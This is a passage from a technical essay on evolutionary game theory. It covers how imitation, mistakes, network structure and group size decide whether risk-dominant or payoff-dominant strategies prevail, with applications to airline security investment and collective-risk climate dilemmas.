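| 0.1 | 1 in 3 million | 0.82% | 0.004% |

At β = 0.1 the exponent is −10.1, so hare's chance of taking over is about 24,000 times stag's and the population practically never hunts stag. At β = 0.01 the exponent is −1.01, and the population still hunts stag more than a quarter of the time. Hare is risk-dominant in both cases, but imitation favours it only moderately when β is 0.01. A larger population has much the same effect as a larger β. With 1,000 hunters and β = 0.01, the exponent is −10.0.

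The share of time spent at each equilibrium also doesn't show how soon a population will switch. At β = 0.1, a population that hunts stag resists about 120 newcomers on average before one converts it to hare. If a newcomer appears once every 100,000 steps, stag hunting lasts about 12 million steps. Antal and colleagues warn that, under strong selection, a population in a coordination game stays at one equilibrium for so long that the stationary distribution may take a very long time to emerge. Firms choosing safety precautions do not have millions of decisions ahead of them, so where they start may matter more than the long-run share suggests.

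People also experiment more than the rare-mutation assumption allows. Antal and colleagues proved that the exact condition above still determines which strategy is more common on average, at any mutation rate and any selection strength. When the two sides of the condition are equal, A's payoff lead in a population with j A players is the same as B's in a population with j B players. The process then treats the strategies alike, so they are equally common, and raising either of A's payoffs can only make A more common. The proof requires copying to depend only on payoff differences, which is true of the Fermi rule but not of every learning rule. When experiments are frequent, the condition still shows which strategy is more common, but the formula for the share of time no longer applies.

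### Better than luck: the one-third law

A strategy can be more likely to take over than its rival but still unlikely to do so. In a population of Z players who copy at random, a single newcomer's strategy has a 1/Z chance of taking over, since every player's strategy is equally likely to be the last one left. Biologists call this neutral drift. In 2004, Martin Nowak and co-authors found that in coordination games, selection improves on that chance only under a stricter condition than risk dominance. In a large population under weak selection, A's chance exceeds 1/Z only if its tipping share is below one third.

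When β is very small, exp{−y} is close to 1 − y, and the formula for A's fixation probability becomes

ρ(A) ≈ 1 / (Z − β·S)

where S adds up D(1), then D(1) + D(2), and so on up to the sum of all the leads. A beats drift if S is positive. The lead D(1) appears in all Z − 1 of these sums, D(2) in Z − 2 of them, and D(Z − 1) only in the last. The mixtures with few A players therefore count for most. With these weights, A's average share of the population is not one half but one third, and since A's lead changes in a straight line with its share, S is positive in a large population when A is ahead at a share of one third:

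u(A,A) + 2u(A,B) > u(B,A) + 2u(B,B)

In a coordination game, this condition is equivalent to x* < 1/3. Traulsen and Hauert explain the result by noting that, on average, an invading strategy meets its own strategy in a third of its interactions and the other strategy in two thirds.

The same reasoning applied to B gives a second threshold at two thirds, so there are four possibilities:

| Tipping share of A | Lone A player, compared with drift | Lone B player, compared with drift | More likely to take over |
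|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Better | Worse | A |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Worse | Worse | A |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | Worse | Worse | B |
| Above 2/3 | Worse | Better | B |

Stag's tipping share of 0.75 puts it in the last row, so selection helps hare to invade. In Mailath's work team, high effort has a tipping share of 0.6, so selection works against newcomers of both kinds, and low effort prevails in the long run only because selection hinders it less. A precaution with a tipping share of 0.4 would be the more common choice over a long enough time, but a firm that introduced it would be less likely to be widely copied than if its rivals had ignored payoffs.

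The one-third law holds under narrower conditions than the one-half rule. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) ties it to cases in which the fixation probability is close to a linear function of β. Selection must therefore be weak relative to population size, which Traulsen and Hauert express as Z times β being far below 1. In the table for the 100 hunters, the law fails when selection is stronger. A lone hare hunter's chance of fixation is 1.14 per cent at β = 0.01, above the 1 per cent that drift gives, but only 0.82 per cent at β = 0.1, although hare's tipping share is 0.25 in both cases. The first few hare hunters earn less than the stag hunters around them, and stronger selection makes them more likely to disappear before they become numerous.

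Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size in evolutionary game theory*, made this precise by taking the two limits in either order, for a model in which players reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. If selection becomes weak before the population becomes large, the one-third law follows. If the population becomes large first, a newcomer is more likely to take over than under neutral drift only if it does at least as well as the residents from the start, which neither strategy does in a coordination game. In both orders, the strategy with the larger row total has the higher fixation probability. This is a good reason for a modeller to rely on the one-half rule when asking which of two habits will prevail, rather than whether a particular newcomer will succeed.

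### Groups of more than two

Many precautions involve more than two parties at a time. Suppose players meet in groups of N, and let u(A; k) be the payoff to an A player when k of the other N − 1 members play A, with u(B; k) the same for a B player. Kurokawa and Ihara found in 2009 that, under weak selection in a large population, A is more likely to take over than B when

u(A; 0) + u(A; 1) + … + u(A; N − 1) > u(B; 0) + u(B; 1) + … + u(B; N − 1)

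With N = 2, this is the familiar sum inequality. The terms have equal weights because, averaged over all mixtures of the population, a player is equally likely to find any number of A players among the other N − 1. Van Damme and Carlsson's hunters arrived at the same assumption because they could not observe the number of hares exactly.

The two approaches therefore agree about the group stag hunt. Hunting stag gives a payoff of 1 only when all N players do it, so its payoffs add up to 1, while the payoffs from hunting a hare worth h add up to N × h. Imitation also favours stag only if h is below 1/N. If a precaution works only when every member of a group takes it, adding members makes it harder for the precaution to spread.

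Gokhale and Traulsen extended the one-third law to groups in 2010. Their condition multiplies the payoffs by N when no other member plays A, by N − 1 when one does, and so on down to 1 when all do. In the group stag hunt, stag is more likely to take over than under neutral drift only if h is below 2/(N(N + 1)), which is one third for two hunters and less than 0.02 for ten. Chalub and Souza (2014), in *Fixation in large populations*, recovered both group conditions from a single approximation that treats the share of A players as continuous.

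Group games often also have stable mixtures, as when a few careful members are enough to protect everyone and the rest can skip the precautions. Both conditions are then less informative. They still compare the chances of the two uniform populations, but Traulsen and Hauert note that the time a population takes to leave a stable mixture grows exponentially with its size. Chalub and Souza (2026), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, worked out which stable mixtures of the replicator equation have a counterpart in large finite populations. In two-player games, only an even split does. From any other stable mixture, the strategy with the larger row total is almost certain to take over eventually, but a large population may keep both strategies in use for any period of practical interest.

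## Conditions under which the risk-dominant strategy is not the one selected

Mailath and colleagues count mistakes on the assumption that a hunter is equally likely to make one whatever the others are doing. If stag hunters rarely make mistakes, the 25 simultaneous mistakes needed to move the group from stag to hare may take longer to occur than the 76 needed to move it from hare to stag.

### Mistakes that depend on the situation

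Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed that which strategy is selected can depend on how mistake rates vary with the state of the population. In their example, A earns 8 against A and 0 against B, while B earns 4 against A and 6 against B. B is risk-dominant, and A's tipping share is 0.6, so among Z players about 0.4Z mistakes are enough to leave the all-A state and about 0.6Z to leave the all-B state. Suppose that players err with probability ε where B is the best reply, but with probability εᵃ where A is. The population then leaves all A with a probability of roughly ε raised to the power 0.4aZ, and all B with a probability of roughly ε raised to the power 0.6Z. If a exceeds 3/2, the population is less likely to leave all A than all B, and as mistakes become rare it spends nearly all its time at all A.

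In Skyrms's stag hunt, *a* would have to exceed 3. For example, if hare hunters err in one choice out of ten, stag hunters would have to err in fewer than about one out of a thousand.

Bergin and Lipman proved that any outcome that could persist without mistakes can be the long-run prediction under suitable error rates, however small those rates are. But a constant ratio between the rates is not enough to change the prediction. For example, if stag hunters always make half as many mistakes as hare hunters, hare still prevails as mistakes become rare.

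Large differences in error rates are plausible if "mistakes" are experiments. People at the worse equilibrium have reason to try something else, while people who already earn the highest payoff in the game have little. Bergin and Lipman do not insist on this explanation, but they conclude that nobody can say which error rates are reasonable without a theory of why errors happen.

*Evolution and refinement with endogenous mistake probabilities* (Van Damme and Weibull, 2000) models players who can make mistakes less likely by taking more care. Care is costly, and perfect care is infinitely costly, so players take more care where they would lose more by making a mistake. With one of the paper's cost functions, the probability of a mistake is δ / (δ + loss), where δ is the weight of the cost of care. In the stag hunt, a hunter who makes a mistake loses 1 when everyone else hunts stag and 3 when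 everyone else hunts hare. At δ = 0.1, stag hunters make mistakes 9.1 per cent of the time and hare hunters 3.2 per cent. Hare, the risk-dominant strategy, is now harder to leave for two reasons, because leaving it takes more mistakes and each mistake is less likely. As δ shrinks, the ratio between the two rates approaches 3 rather than growing without limit, so hare is still selected as mistakes become rare. Van Damme and Weibull proved that the risk-dominant strategy is also selected more generally, under some regularity conditions on the cost of care.

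Kolstad, in *Evolution with endogenous mutations*, replies that this result comes from assuming that players set their error rates according to what a mistake would lose them, not from the cost of care. With a scanner price of 95, departing from the common practice costs an airline 15 if neither screens and 5 if both do, so on van Damme and Weibull's account departures are rarer when neither screens. But when neither screens, each airline already loses 280, and if heavy losses make airlines experiment, departures are more common in that case. The comparison between u(A,A) and u(B,B), which the row totals ignore, then matters again.

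*How Noise Matters* (Blume, 1994) gives a condition under which the details of the noise don't change which equilibrium is selected. The odds of choosing A over B must depend only on the payoff difference, and this dependence must stay the same if the two strategies swap names. The Fermi rule has this symmetry. Blume's players respond to the current mix of strategies instead of copying individuals, and with symmetric noise a large population of them always ends up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. For any noise without this symmetry, there is some coordination game in which they end up at the other equilibrium.

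Symmetric noise no longer determines which equilibrium is selected when players meet in groups, because payoffs then need not be linear in the share of A players. Blume's example has the same form as the three-hunter stag hunt, in which stag pays 1 if all three hunt it and hare pays h for certain. If a share p of the population hunts stag, stag's expected payoff exceeds hare's by p² − h. If all mistakes are equally likely, stag is selected only if its tipping share, the square root of h, is below one half, so h must be below 1/4. If the log odds of choosing stag are proportional to the payoff difference, stag is selected whenever h is below 1/3. Both kinds of noise are symmetric, but when h is 0.3 the first selects hare and the second selects stag.

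### Copying whoever did best

In Mailath and colleagues' model, every hunter meets every other hunter before anyone changes strategy, so payoffs don't depend on luck in the draw of partners. In *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) let players meet in random pairs and copy the strategy with the higher realised average payoff. As mistakes become rare, the population settles on the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

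Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, explains the mechanism with a simpler rule: everyone copies the single most successful player. Suppose 100 hunters all hunt hare and two of them try stag by mistake. If those two happen to meet, each earns 4, more than anyone else, and the others copy them. To leave stag, the population needs a round in which no two stag hunters meet, which takes at least 50 mistakes. Robson and Vega-Redondo's own rule requires only about 20, still far more than the two needed to move from hare to stag.

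The two experimenters have only a 1 in 99 chance of meeting each other. This does not matter if mistakes are rare enough, because one lucky draw is then more likely than 18 more mistakes. *Random matching adaptive dynamics* notes that the result holds even if players change partners any finite number of times before they adjust. With ten rounds, however, two stag hunters would have to draw each other at least eight times to average a payoff of more than 3, and the chance of that is about one in 200 trillion. At any realistic error rate, 100 hunters would therefore behave as if everyone had met everyone. Consistent with this, Miękisz found in *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players* that long-run behaviour under random matching depends on both the population size and the mutation level.

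Copying the best performer can also favour stag hunting when people meet only their neighbours. Weidenholzer describes work with Carlos Alós-Ferrer on players arranged in a circle, each of whom copies the highest earner within reach. Hare hunting prevails if each player has one neighbour on either side, but if each has three, six adjacent stag hunters are enough for stag hunting to start taking over. The middle two each hunt with five other stag hunters and earn 20 in total, while every hare hunter earns 18. The nearest hare hunters can see this and switch, so the cluster grows.

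### Rules that depend on payoff ratios

*Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994), which builds on joint work with Richard Vaughan, models players who learn unreliably. From time to time, a player compares recent earnings, which include a random shock, with a fixed aspiration. If the earnings fall short, the player gives up the current strategy and copies a random member of the population. In this model, the payoff-dominant equilibrium is sometimes selected even when the other equilibrium is risk-dominant.

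In Mailath's work-team example, a worker who makes high effort earns 5 if their partner does too and 0 otherwise, while a worker who makes low effort always earns 3. Suppose the aspiration is 2.5 and the shock is equally likely to take any value from −2.5 to 2.5. Then a worker who earns 5 never gives up their strategy, one who earns 3 gives it up with probability 0.4, and one who earns 0 always gives it up.

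The number of high-effort workers rises by one when a low-effort worker gives up and copies a high-effort one, and falls by one in the reverse case. The odds of a rise rather than a fall at each step are the low-effort worker's probability of giving up divided by the high-effort worker's. Multiplying these ratios over all the mixtures, as in the fixation ratio of the previous section, makes a high-effort newcomer in a team of 100 about 160 times as likely to take over as a low-effort one. High effort has this advantage even though low effort is risk-dominant, because workers in a nearly uniform high-effort team are so content that they hardly ever give up. But if workers also have about a 5 per cent chance of giving up for unrelated reasons, low effort prevails again in a large population.

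Ratios also matter in the Moran process, biology's standard model, which *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* (Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues, 2013) describes. At each step, one individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces another individual chosen at random. Fitness is often 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the strength of selection. When w is small, the ratio of two fitnesses depends almost entirely on the payoff difference, so the sum inequality determines which strategy is selected, as usual.

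Strong selection changes this. If a shared stag is worth 7 instead of 4, stag is risk-dominant, with a row total of 7 against 6 for hare. In a large population, however, the Moran process favours stag only when the selection strength w is below about 0.45. Above that, the low fitness of the first few stag hunters outweighs the high fitness of the later ones. At w = 1, a lone stag hunter has zero fitness and leaves no offspring, so stag can never take over, however much a shared stag is worth.

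This reversal depends on fitness being a linear function of payoff. If fitness is instead an exponential function of payoff, the ratio of two fitnesses depends only on the payoff difference, and the sum inequality holds at any selection strength.

### A third strategy

With only two strategies and pairwise meetings, changing the selection strength cannot change which strategy is more common under imitation. Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, proved that this breaks down with three strategies. A small example shows why pairwise tests can then mislead:

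| | Meets A | Meets B | Meets C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plays A** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Plays B** | −0.5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Plays C** | −0.5 | −5 | 0 |

A has the larger row total against both B and C, by 1 in each case. B loses to A by 1 but beats C by 10. With 100 players, the Fermi rule and rare mutations, the shares of time are:

| Selection strength β | All A | All B | All C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 36% | 42% | 22% |
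| 0.1 | 98.7% | 1.3% | Under 0.1% |

When selection is weak, the strategy with the largest total lead over its rivals is selected, and B's large lead over C gives it the largest total. When selection is strong, the strategy with the lead in each pair nearly always takes over, however narrow that lead is, so the population ends up at A. As selection strengthens, the selected strategy switches from B to A at a β of about 0.012.

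Checking both extremes of selection strength can miss changes in the strategies' ranking between them. Wu and colleagues proved this for any smooth copying rule in which a larger payoff advantage makes copying more likely. In a large enough population, for any given selection strength, there is a three-strategy game in which two strategies swap ranks at exactly that strength, even though all three are equally common without selection and under infinitely strong selection. When Wu and colleagues drew payoffs at random, about a quarter of three-strategy games had at least one change in ranking, and the proportion rose quickly as they added strategies. A modeller with three strategies should therefore calculate each strategy's share of time over a range of selection strengths, and use the pairwise tests to help explain the results.

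A third strategy can change which strategy is selected even if nobody would ever want to use it. Weidenholzer describes an example by Kim and Wong. In the original game, A earns 3 against A and 2 against B, while B earns 0 against A and 4 against B, so A is risk-dominant. Kim and Wong add a strategy C that is terrible for whoever chooses it and also harms the other players, A players much more than B players. If the harm is large enough, a single player choosing C by mistake makes B the best reply for everyone else, and the population leaves A. The example is contrived, but it shows that the number of mistakes needed to move a population depends on which other strategies players could choose by mistake.

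### How long the population takes

Even where the risk-dominant strategy wins in the long run, a population may never adopt it in practice, because the wait for enough simultaneous mistakes grows exponentially with population size. Doubling the population roughly squares the wait. Under the Fermi rule, the same problem arises without simultaneous mistakes. A new strategy has to keep spreading while its share is below the tipping point, where its users earn less than the others, and the number of steps to reach that point also grows in proportion to the population size Z.

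Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines play in a large population where everyone meets everyone else, but that the risk-dominant equilibrium can emerge much sooner if people deal only with a few neighbours. Suppose 100 stag hunters stand in a circle and each hunts with the person on either side. A hunter with one neighbour who hunts hare averages 2 from stag and 3 from hare, so he switches to hare if he chooses his best reply. One hunter's mistaken switch to hare can therefore spread around the whole circle, provided the neighbours react before he goes back to stag. The wait for hare to take over no longer depends on the size of the population. Weidenholzer calculates that leaving hare takes at least 50 mistakes.

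Fast convergence to the risk-dominant strategy hurts stag hunters, but it would help the spread of a risk-dominant precaution. At a scanner price of 85, an airline with two partners does better to screen once one of them does. Fast convergence would help screening only if airlines work out their best replies instead of copying more profitable neighbours.

Local interaction also removes some of the earlier objections. Weidenholzer cites an argument by Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi that, in a large enough population on a circle, a given difference in error rates between states can no longer reverse the selection of the risk-dominant strategy. The number of mistakes needed to introduce that strategy stays fixed as the population grows, while the number needed to remove it keeps rising. The same reasoning holds when Kim and Wong's third strategy is added, because one ruinous choice affects only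 the neighbours.

### Who meets whom

Stag does better when stag hunters can avoid hare hunters. Goyal and Vega-Redondo, whose model Weidenholzer also describes, let players choose their partners and subtract a fixed amount from their payoff for each link. With Skyrms's payoffs and a deduction of 2.5 per link, a hare hunter gains 0.5 from any partner. A stag hunter gains 1.5 from another stag hunter and does not link to anyone else. Stag is then the better choice once more than a third of the population hunts it, compared with three quarters when everyone meets everyone. In a large population, stag prevails in the long run if the deduction is more than 2 but small enough that players still want links.

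Fixed networks can help stag too, because copying between neighbours produces clusters in which stag hunters mostly meet each other. Under weak selection, a single number σ, the structure coefficient, captures this effect. According to *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, A is more common than B when

σ·u(A,A) + u(A,B) > u(B,A) + σ·u(B,B)

The value of σ depends on the network, the updating rule, the population size and the mutation rate, but not on the payoffs. In a large population where everyone meets everyone, σ is 1 and the condition is the familiar sum inequality. As σ grows, payoffs between players using the same strategy count for more, and the condition approaches the test for the preferred collective outcome. In the stag hunt, the condition for stag to be selected is 4σ > 3 + 3σ, which holds when σ exceeds 3.

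That is a demanding requirement. *Properties of interaction networks, structure coefficients, and benefit-to-cost ratios* (2018) gives a formula for networks of N players with d neighbours each:

σ = [(d + 1)N − 4d] / [(d − 1)N]

On a circle, where d is 2, this is 3 − 8/N, which is always just short of what Skyrms's stag hunters need. The table shows how much a shared stag must be worth in a large population, if a hare is still worth 3:

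| Neighbours per player | σ | A shared stag must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 5.45 |
| Everyone | 1 | 6 |

Arranging players in a circle speeds up the spread of hare in Ellison's model, where they choose best replies. When players instead copy successful neighbours, the circle brings stag almost level with hare.

The outcome also depends on how players copy each other. The formula assumes "death-birth" updating, in which a random player drops their strategy and adopts a neighbour's, with more successful neighbours more likely to be copied. Under "birth-death" updating, a successful player is chosen first and passes on their strategy to a random neighbour. *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* (2014) confirms that σ is then 1, so the network does not help stag. A successful stag hunter inside a cluster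 mostly replaces other stag hunters, which cancels the benefit of living among them. Zukewich and colleagues mixed the two rules and found that the benefit disappears completely only when every update is birth-death. They consider results from pure birth-death updating less robust, since real populations are unlikely to follow either rule strictly.

For irregular networks, *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (2016) obtains σ from a simple prisoner's dilemma in which cooperators pay a cost to give their partner a benefit. If cooperation prevails once the benefit exceeds r times the cost, σ is (r + 1)/(r − 1). Stag hunting is therefore selected in Skyrms's game only if r is less than 2. A single coefficient is enough only for games with two strategies. For games with more strategies, *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020) uses three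 coefficients.

Communities can have a similar effect in group games. In *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities*, Pires and Broom (2026) compared a completely mixed population with one divided into nearly isolated communities, using five dilemmas, including shared production and common resource use. Isolation widened the range of costs and benefits under which cooperation evolves, especially where few individuals shared each place. Much of this gain remained when neighbouring communities mixed more.

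## Protecting against shared losses: security investment and climate targets

The two airlines' game changes at scanner prices of 80, 90, 100 and 280. These prices follow from the size of the loss and the two probabilities of suffering it. Kunreuther and Heal meant their model to apply to any precaution that a careless neighbour can undermine, including virus protection on a computer network and sprinklers in an apartment building.

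### Four thresholds for one precaution

Suppose protection costs k. A firm without it causes itself a loss L with probability p, and an unprotected neighbour passes a loss on to it with probability q. The payoffs, counted from the firm's normal income, are:

| | Neighbour protected | Neighbour unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| **Protect** | −k | −k − qL |
| **Do not protect** | −pL | −pL − (1 − p)qL |

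The factor (1 − p) appears because, as with the bombs, only the first loss counts.

Each column gives one threshold. Protecting is the best reply to a protected neighbour if k is below pL, and to an unprotected one if k is below p(1 − q)L. Comparing the two uniform outcomes gives a third threshold, since both firms prefer that both protect if k is below pL + (1 − p)qL. Kunreuther and Heal derive these three but not the risk-dominance line, which follows from the row totals. Protecting has the larger total when

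−2k − qL > −2pL − (1 − p)qL

which simplifies to

k < pL(1 − q/2)

This is halfway between the two best-reply thresholds. With L = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the thresholds at two values of q are:

| Protecting is | if k is below | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the best reply to an unprotected neighbour | p(1 − q)L | 80 | 50 |
| risk-dominant | pL(1 − q/2) | 90 | 75 |
| the best reply to a protected neighbour | pL | 100 | 100 |
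| the preferred collective outcome | pL + (1 − p)qL | 280 | 550 |

When neighbouring firms pose a greater danger to each other, a firm's protection does more for its neighbour and less for the firm itself. This widens the range in which a precaution is worth having but does not spread, from 90–280 to 75–550.

A larger loss does not narrow the range of costs at which a precaution is worth having but does not spread, because all four thresholds are proportional to L. If the loss is ten times as large, a scanner that costs 95 spreads easily, but precautions that cost between 900 and 2,800 now fall in that range.

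### Mostly a prisoner's dilemma

Kunreuther and Heal stress that their problem, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, can have two equilibria, but this happens only when k lies between p(1 − q)L and pL. This interval is narrow because it exists only when both firms might cause a loss at the same time, which is rare. Among the prices at which protection is worth having but is not risk-dominant, a fraction p/(2 − p) produce a coordination game. That is about 5 per cent when p is 0.1, and one in 2,000 when p is 0.001. So when two firms face a rare disaster and a precaution fails to spread, they are almost always in a prisoner's dilemma, and assuring each firm that the other will protect doesn't help.

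Repeated interaction might help. Kunreuther, Silvasi and colleagues (2007) found in *Deterministic and Stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that, in repeated laboratory games of this kind, people's investment in protection depended on whether losses were random, and even more on whether people could learn their counterpart's choice.

Larger groups change the thresholds in different ways. A bomb can destroy only one plane, so adding airlines to the model spreads the danger from each careless one more thinly. With ten airlines instead of two, the price below which an airline screens even if nobody else does rises only from 80 to about 82. A virus, by contrast, can spread from one computer to every other. In a network of N computers, the corresponding threshold is p(1 − q)^(N − 1)L, which falls towards zero as the network grows. Averaging over all possible numbers of protected neighbours, as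 the group version of the sum inequality requires, gives the risk-dominance line

k < pL × [1 − (1 − q)^N] / (Nq)

With 20 computers, L = 1,000 and both probabilities at 0.1, an owner protects regardless of what the others do only if protection costs less than about 14. Protecting has the larger row total at costs up to 44 and is the best reply to a fully protected network at costs up to 100. Everyone is better off with full protection than with none at costs up to 878. Cheap precautions on large networks therefore pose a coordination problem, but most of the cost range in which protection fails to spread is a prisoner's dilemma.

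### Tipping the others

In the coordination range, the tipping share for two-firm meetings is

x* = [k − p(1 − q)L] / (pqL)

It rises from 0 to 1 as k moves from the lower best-reply threshold to the upper one. Kunreuther and Heal ask how to get a population to what they call a critical mass, and mention subsidies for the first to invest.

Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, found that when firms differ, one firm's investment in security can sometimes lead all the others to invest. In their example, three airlines exchange bags. Airlines 1 and 2 each have a 10 per cent chance of losing a plane to a bomb among their own passengers' bags, and a scanner costs each of them 85. Airline 3 is more dangerous to its partners, giving each a 25 per cent chance of losing a plane to one of its bags. While airline 3 does not screen, a scanner is worth at most 75 to airlines 1 and 2, so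 neither buys one whatever the other does. If a subsidy or a regulator gets airline 3 to screen, a scanner becomes worth at least 90 to each of them, and both buy one.

Heal and Kunreuther call a group of firms that can tip the rest a critical coalition. If each firm is equally dangerous to all its partners, the smallest critical coalition consists of the firms that do the most total harm to others. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) adds that this coalition is also the cheapest to move. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore start with the most dangerous firms, even if others are easier to persuade. However, tipping cannot bring in a firm whose protection costs more than the loss it can expect to cause itself by going unprotected. Such a firm has to be in the coalition from the start. In a prisoner's dilemma every firm is in this position, so the regulator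 must change every firm's payoffs.

Kunreuther and Heal calculate the smallest fine that makes protection worthwhile for a firm even when no other firm invests in it. For two airlines, this fine is k − p(1 − q)L, or 15 when the scanner costs 95 and 70 when it costs 150. At a cost of 95, the government could abolish the fine once both airlines had scanners, because each would then want to keep screening. At 150, both would stop screening as soon as the fine was removed.

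Liability for harm to others would come close to solving both cases. A firm that had to pay for the losses it passed on would protect itself whenever k was below (p + q)L. In the airline example this threshold is 300, slightly above the 280 at which protection stops being worthwhile. But the source of a loss can be hard to prove. Experts needed many months to trace the bag that destroyed the Pan Am flight. Ordinary insurance does not help much, because each insurer pays for its own client's losses whoever caused them. A single insurer that covered every firm would have reason to make them all protect themselves.

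For some precautions, by contrast, one person's protection replaces another's. People have less reason to get vaccinated if everyone around them already is, so Kunreuther and Heal expect a mixture of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) analyses a game in which two players each choose how much to spend on protection that benefits both. When full protection is worth half its cost parameter, each player in equilibrium provides a third of the maximum, relying partly on the other. If each wrongly assumes that the other will provide nothing, each provides half, and both end up better off. The same pessimism would only make the airlines less willing to buy scanners.

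### A target that the whole group must reach

In the collective-risk dilemma, a group has to raise a fixed sum or risk losing what its members have left. Manfred Milinski and co-authors introduced it in 2008 with an experiment about climate change. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeated part of the experiment, each member of a six-person group received €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not contributed, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, the risk of losing all their remaining money was 90 per cent for some groups, 50 per cent for others and 10 per cent for the rest.

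Half of the groups reached the target at the 90 per cent risk, one in ten did at 50 per cent, and none did at 10 per cent. An equal share of the target is €20 each, which leaves every player with €20. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep €36 at the lowest risk, €20 at the middle one and €4 at the highest. Judged by average earnings, and leaving aside any value they put on the advertisement or on certainty, the players themselves stood to gain from reaching the target only at the 90 per cent risk. The worrying result is therefore that half of the groups failed at that risk.

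*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) works out the equilibria of this game. Contributing nothing is an equilibrium whenever the risk is below 100 per cent, because a lone contributor cannot reach the target. Reaching the target exactly is an equilibrium only if the risk is at least 50 per cent and no player gives more than the risk multiplied by €40.

Suppose players can give only their equal share or nothing, so the group reaches the target only if all six contribute. At a 90 per cent risk, a player who gives €20 keeps €20 if the other five do the same, and otherwise expects to keep €2. A player who gives nothing always expects to keep €4. If we add the expected payoffs for each possible number of other contributors, from zero to five, the total is €30 for contributing and €24 for giving nothing. Contributing has the larger total whenever the risk is above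 six sevenths, or about 86 per cent, so the experiment's highest risk only just meets the condition. Even at that risk, contributing is the better choice only if the chance that all five others contribute is more than one in nine. In a population that forms groups at random, this requires at least 64 per cent contributors. Real groups can do better than this calculation suggests, because they see each round's contributions and can make up a shortfall.

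Huynh and colleagues prove that within any group, a player who contributes less than another expects to earn more, whether or not the group succeeds, unless failure makes the loss certain. People who copy the highest earner in their own group will therefore contribute less over time. Contributions can spread by imitation only if people also compare themselves with members of other groups.

### Risk, group size and the tipping share

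*Risk of collective failure provides an escape* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) studies a large population in which people make such comparisons. Groups of N form at random, and each player contributes either a fraction f of an endowment or nothing. If a group has fewer than M contributors, its members lose their endowments with probability r.

A contribution benefits the person who makes it only if it completes the target, so exactly M − 1 of the other N − 1 members must be contributors. If a share x of the population contributes, the probability of this is

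Γ(x) = [(N − 1)! / ((M − 1)! (N − M)!)] × x^(M − 1) × (1 − x)^(N − M)

and contributors earn more than non-contributors when Γ(x) is greater than f/r. When contributors are rare, one more makes no difference because the group fails anyway. When they are common, one more makes no difference because the group succeeds anyway. Contributing therefore pays only at intermediate shares. The lower end of that range is a tipping share, and the upper end is a stable mixture of contributors and free riders.

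In one of Santos and Pacheco's examples, groups of six need three contributors, and each contributes a tenth of the endowment. Contributing can then survive only if the risk is above 29 per cent. Solving the condition at three higher risks gives:

| Risk of loss if the group fails | Tipping share | Stable share of contributors | Groups that reach the target at the stable share |
|---|---|---|---|
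| 30% | 34% | 46% | 58% |
| 50% | 20% | 63% | 86% |
| 100% | 12% | 74% | 95% |

A higher risk makes contributing easier to start and more common once started. But a population without contributors stays that way, even when failure means certain ruin, unless something pushes the share of contributors past the tipping point.

Everyone contributing is better than no one contributing if r is greater than f, which in the example means a risk above 10 per cent. The row totals give equal weight to every number of other contributors from 0 to N − 1, and a player's contribution decides the outcome at exactly one of those N values. Contributing therefore has the larger total if r/N is greater than f, which in the example means a risk above 60 per cent, whatever the target M. The gap between the two conditions widens as the group grows. The second condition is only a rough guide, because this game often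 settles into a mixture.

In a finite population, chance can push the share of contributors past the tipping point. Santos and Pacheco calculated the long-run behaviour of 50 players who occasionally choose at random. When the risk was high, contributors prevailed most of the time, wherever the population had started. A tipping share of 12 per cent is only six of the 50 players, and random choices will produce six contributors fairly often.

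These results depend on how contributions are counted after a disaster. Santos and Pacheco's formulas subtract the contribution even from players who lose everything, whereas in Milinski's experiment those players were no worse off for having contributed. With six players and a fair share of half the endowment, contributing never has the larger row total under the formulas, but it does under the experiment's rules when the risk is above 86 per cent. The model therefore understates the appeal of contributing when contributions are large.

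Contributing is harder to sustain in larger groups, because one person's contribution is less likely to be decisive. If half of each group must contribute, again at a tenth of the endowment, the smallest risk at which contributing can survive is 23 per cent for groups of four, 42 per cent for groups of 12 and 86 per cent for groups of 48. Santos and Pacheco conclude that several agreements among small groups of countries may work better than world summits. This inference is sound for local problems such as a shared river, but weaker for the climate, because each group in the model avoids its own disaster by meeting its own target, whereas a region that cuts its emissions still suffers from everyone else's.

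### When the risk and the protection change

The basic model treats risk and cost as fixed. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026), both fall as more people contribute and rise as fewer do. The worst state, with no contributors, maximum risk and maximum cost, is stable for all parameter values. Some values also produce one or two stable states with contributors, and the starting levels of risk, cost and contributions then determine which state the population reaches. In an example with groups of eight that need five contributors, an endowment of 2 and certain loss on failure, cutting only the cost, from 0.3 to 0.1, lowers the tipping share from 36 to 24 per cent.

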